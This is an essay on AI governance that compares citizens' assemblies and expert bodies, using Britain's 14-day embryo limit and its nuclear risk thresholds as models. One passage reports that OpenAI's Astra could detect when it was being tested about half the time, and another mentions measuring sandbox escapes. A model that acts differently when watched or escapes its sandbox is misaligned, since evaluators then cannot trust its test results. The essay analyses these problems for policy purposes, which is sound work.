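Several schemes give the public and experts separate tasks, because even an extra year would not enable a citizens' assembly to check a company's training logs or evaluators to say how much risk a country should accept. Christiano made a similar division, in which citizens choose society's aims and experts work out how to achieve them. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that assemblies set out society's values, the risk it will accept and, in advance, the limits of emergency action. Specialists would diagnose incidents, officials would respond within those limits, and an assembly would later judge whether they had acted legitimately.

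The post does not say who decides whether a problem is technical. After the Medicare breach in Australia, specialists and politicians disagreed about whether the problem was technical. Any division of labour needs someone to settle these disputes. Britain has decades of experience with two such arrangements.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1982, four years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born, the British government asked the moral philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on the technology. Most of its 16 members were not scientists, and only one, Anne McLaren, did research on embryos. Three bodies then made separate decisions.

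| Body | What it decided |
|---|---|
| Warnock committee, 1984 | Recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days, under licence. Three members opposed all such research, and four others opposed creating embryos for it |
| Parliament, 1990 | Made the limit law after a free vote, in which the Commons backed research by 364 to 193 |
| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), since 1991 | Decides which projects get a licence and inspects laboratories, but cannot license work beyond the limit |

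Laypeople have a guaranteed majority on the authority. Its chair and deputy chair cannot be doctors or embryo researchers, and professionals must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains that the law forbids growing an embryo for more than 14 days or past the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that shows where the body will form, and an embryo can split into twins until about then. These biological facts were a reason to put the limit there, but they could not prove that an embryo deserves more protection on day 15. Warnock also had a practical reason, quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026): "everyone can count up to 14". An inspector can check compliance without having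 a view on the moral status of embryos.

Courts settle disputes over what the law covers. In 2001 anti-abortion campaigners argued that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos because it defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. The High Court agreed, and Parliament hurriedly banned reproductive cloning. In 2003 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the Act had covered cloned embryos. Two years later they held that the authority could license tests to find an embryo whose tissue matched a sick sibling's. The campaigners lost both cases but got an impartial ruling on whether the authority was exceeding the powers Parliament had given it.

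### Pressure to move the limit

For its first 25 years, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. In 2016, two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that laboratories now destroy embryos because the law requires it, not because the technique fails. The rule's long survival is therefore weaker evidence for this way of dividing decisions than it seems.

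BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that in November 2024 the HFEA, the UK's fertility regulator, recommended changing the law so that researchers could apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days. The decision belongs to Parliament, the article adds, so the regulator could argue openly for a different limit but could not adopt one.

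Both sides claim public support. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favours the extension, cites polls from 2017 and 2022 and a public dialogue from 2023 as signs that people are open to it. Right To Life UK, which opposes it, cites an HFEA consultation in which 97% of 4,563 members of the public rejected letting ministers make future changes through secondary legislation, which Parliament can accept or reject but normally can't amend. That question was not about the extension itself, and the respondents chose to take part, so they may not resemble the wider public. Their objection is still a good one, because the proposal would have moved much of the control over the limit from Parliament to ministers.

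The Nuffield Council is now reviewing the rule with money from Wellcome, a medical research foundation. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) announced that more than 100 people from across the country would deliberate. In May 2026, the HFEA (2026) expected the final report that autumn. The review can only advise, so if the summit and the scientists disagree, Parliament will have to choose between them.

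### How Britain set its limits on industrial risk

Nuclear safety has no equivalent of day 14, because every reactor carries some risk. Frank Layfield, the lawyer who ran the long public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 and later extended to other industries.

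| Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Keep it there; the regulator regards it as broadly acceptable |

HSE officials chose the figures by comparing them with risks people already lived with. They set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000, about the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. They made the public's limit ten times stricter, which put it close to the average Briton's yearly chance of dying on the roads. One in a million was very small compared with the other dangers of daily life.

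These comparisons involve a value judgement, since people choose to drive and benefit from it, while a plant's neighbours may get no benefit. Layfield thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. The regulator invited comments on its figures, but Parliament never voted on them. The law requires only that operators do what is reasonably practicable. Experts proposed the limits and the public largely went along with them, so the figures have less input legitimacy than the 14-day rule.

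Between the two limits, most of the argument is about cost. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000. Together, they would expect one death a century. A safety system that halved the risk for 40 years would prevent 0.2 deaths on average. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is worth £400,000. The operator can refuse to install the system only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so it would probably have to install the system if it cost £1 million but not if it cost £50 million.

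The operator also makes the first estimate of the risk. Its engineers work out how an accident could happen and combine the chances of each failure. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 demands. If a flood could disable both pumps, the true chance would be far higher. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, a public body, examines the operator's analysis, inspects the site and can refuse permission to run the reactor.

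### What a public risk limit for frontier AI would need

A legislature could adopt 1 in 10,000 a year as the limit for AI too, perhaps on an assembly's advice. But regulators would first have to agree on the size of the risk. The table below converts three estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI into yearly averages, assuming the risk is spread evenly over time. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate comes from The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, and the others from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

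| Source | Estimate | Yearly average | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% within 30 years | 0.35–0.74% | 35–74 times the limit |
| Median AI expert | 3% by 2100 | 0.039% | About 4 times the limit |
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | About half the limit |

The same limit would stop AI development under Hinton's estimate and allow it, with precautions, under the superforecasters'. Whoever chose the estimate would in effect make the decision that the public thought it had made. The limit may also be too lax for extinction risk, since it was meant for people who live near a hazard, and extinction would kill everyone.

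Smaller harms are easier to study, but testing for rare failures takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble real use. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A public limit would therefore have to specify what happens when nobody can measure the risk. If AI companies had the same burden of proof as a nuclear operator, OpenAI would probably have had to delay Astra's release.

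The limit would also have to cover the whole industry. In guidance published in 2001, the HSE treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance at a single site is above 1 in 5,000. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a similar threshold, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, in its definition of catastrophic risk. If 20 models each just met the HSE's limit, the yearly chance of such an accident from at least one of them would be about 1 in 250. Someone would have to set a total for the industry and divide it among companies that each want the largest share. Companies also could not be allowed to change the limit. The Business Times reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies have changed their own thresholds as competition has increased.

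It would be more practical for the public body to set limits on things evaluators can observe, such as how often a model escapes a sandbox or how long a company takes to report an escape. Like the 14-day limit, these would be only rough substitutes for the danger itself. They would also go out of date much faster, so the law would need to specify who could update them and when elected politicians had to approve the change.

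### Landemore and Tang's assembly on the pace of AI

A national limit would not bind a developer in another country. To address this, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang think the race between companies, and between the United States and China, is less hopeless than it looks because it resembles what game theorists call a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat for days, but each is tempted to leave for a hare if they doubt the others will stay.

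An example with invented payoffs for one country shows how trust matters:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is the better choice when:

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3

A country that is 60% sure its rival will slow down will still race, though both would be better off slowing down. Better assurance that the rival will slow down could lead the country to do the same without being forced.

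Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Evaluators inside the companies could verify and report whether a lab is keeping to the agreed pace. But rival governments have little reason to trust evaluators whom the labs hire and who apply the labs' own thresholds. The witness would be a group of citizens with no stake in the companies or the governments.

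Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a way to build up to a global assembly the month before:

1. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to consult people around the world, and AI models would turn the answers into an interim statement of what AI should and should never do.
2. People would discuss and revise the statement with one another online, with AI facilitators.
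3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier versions. The UN would convene it.

When the plan's stages produce conflicting results, those of the slower, more careful stages prevail. Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity, that AI models' values can be more extreme than those of the people they summarise, and that a few companies control the models. The August plan depends on companies for its reach and on governments for money and official standing, which would make it hard to achieve the independence called for in the September essay.

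### Would anyone obey the assembly?

Landemore does not expect the result to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners cite. States that refused to take part might lose diplomatic credibility, joint safety research or favourable access to chips. Restricting chip access is a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design most of the best AI chips. Landemore concedes that many countries violate the declaration daily. A norm that takes decades to gain influence would also not help much with a danger expected in a year or two.

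The race also may not be a stag hunt. If racing alone is worth 5 in the example instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and no witness can change that. Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests payoffs of this kind. Beijing was also unenthusiastic about a slowdown. Its foreign ministry answered the calls for one with a warning about fearmongering and "vicious competition", according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). Landemore and Tang can reply that leaders would value a lead less if they came to see an uncontrolled race as a danger to themselves. That is plausible, but the assembly would then have to change governments' goals before it could reassure them.

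In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hope for an assembly that would inform and mobilize millions of people. Public pressure could be a real force in a democracy, but it would be much weaker in China, where the government could also intimidate members of the assembly.

It is also unclear how much citizens would add as witnesses. They could question evaluators in public and expose evasive answers, but they could not inspect a data centre themselves. If the Chinese government distrusted the evaluators, it would have little reason to trust an assembly that relied on them. Inspectors chosen by both governments, as in arms control treaties, seem better suited to verification, and the assembly could then judge what pace is acceptable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more generally against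 basing democracy on temporary assemblies and for focusing on enduring publics. That objection applies here because witnesses to a slowdown would have to keep watching for years.

### Two conditions for superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in, so experts and the public would each have a veto over lifting it. Unlike most schemes, the statement has a default if the two disagree: the ban continues. It does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

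"Broad scientific consensus" could mean that 90% of experts agree, but people would first have to decide who the experts are. Polls of engineers at AI companies and of security researchers might give different answers. "Safe" also needs a numerical threshold, since someone who accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe and someone who accepts one in a million could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a system is safe. The UN's scientific panel is one possible judge. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, sees the panel as a step towards an international consensus. To act as judge, though, the panel would need to publish how its members divided, which it did not do in its preliminary report, and governments would have to give it a task well beyond summarising research.

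The ban may also be circular, because researchers might be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without experimenting on systems close to it. A supporter could accept this and argue that we shouldn't build a technology that can't be studied safely. The ban would still need a body to decide which experiments to allow.

Public buy-in is just as hard to define. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls used different wording, and the 22-point gap between their results could determine whether support counts as "strong". None of them measured whether people would permit the building of superintelligence. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) says that polling gives only broad indications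 of how people would evaluate particular proposals.

A referendum would give a more definite answer, and a vote in parliament would also give voters someone to hold responsible. Both are national, but superintelligence could endanger people everywhere. If Americans voted yes and Kenyans voted no, pooling the votes would let large countries decide for small ones, while requiring every country's consent would give each a veto. Such details would determine whether the ban was temporary or permanent, though the statement's supporters could leave them to a treaty.

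### Where the division breaks down

One danger is that experts control the public's decision by choosing its options and information. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative Americans who would serve two-year terms and select, but not write, three constitutions for AI models. Frontier AI labs would supply some of the candidates, and the government's testing body, CAISI, would probably help compile and vet the council's three months of training. If every candidate were written on the assumption that companies should keep building more capable models, the council would have no alternative to choose. It would have more control if it could reject the whole list and call its own witnesses.

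Officials can also consult people after making up their minds, and even a court that enforces a fair procedure can't make them open to persuasion. The British government promised the fullest public consultation before deciding whether to support new nuclear power stations, then announced its support in July 2006. Greenpeace sued, and in February 2007 the High Court ruled that the consultation had been seriously flawed. Prime Minister Tony Blair said the ruling would not affect the policy. The government consulted again and reached the same conclusion in 2008.

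Disputes are hardest to settle when experts and the public have both done their jobs and still disagree. Suppose evaluators report that a company has met every safety limit, but an assembly wants development to slow down because people need time to find new work. Landemore and Tang's division of roles doesn't make clear whether the company may continue.

Even a clear rule may not last. In Cumbria, the search for an underground site for nuclear waste could go ahead only if both the county council and the local borough councils agreed. In January 2013 two boroughs voted to continue, the county voted against, and the search stopped as the rule required. The next year the government changed its policy so that no single level of local government could block a search. An assembly's veto over AI could be removed just as easily if it rested on a minister's promise. If it were in a statute, the government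 would at least have to ask the legislature publicly to repeal it.
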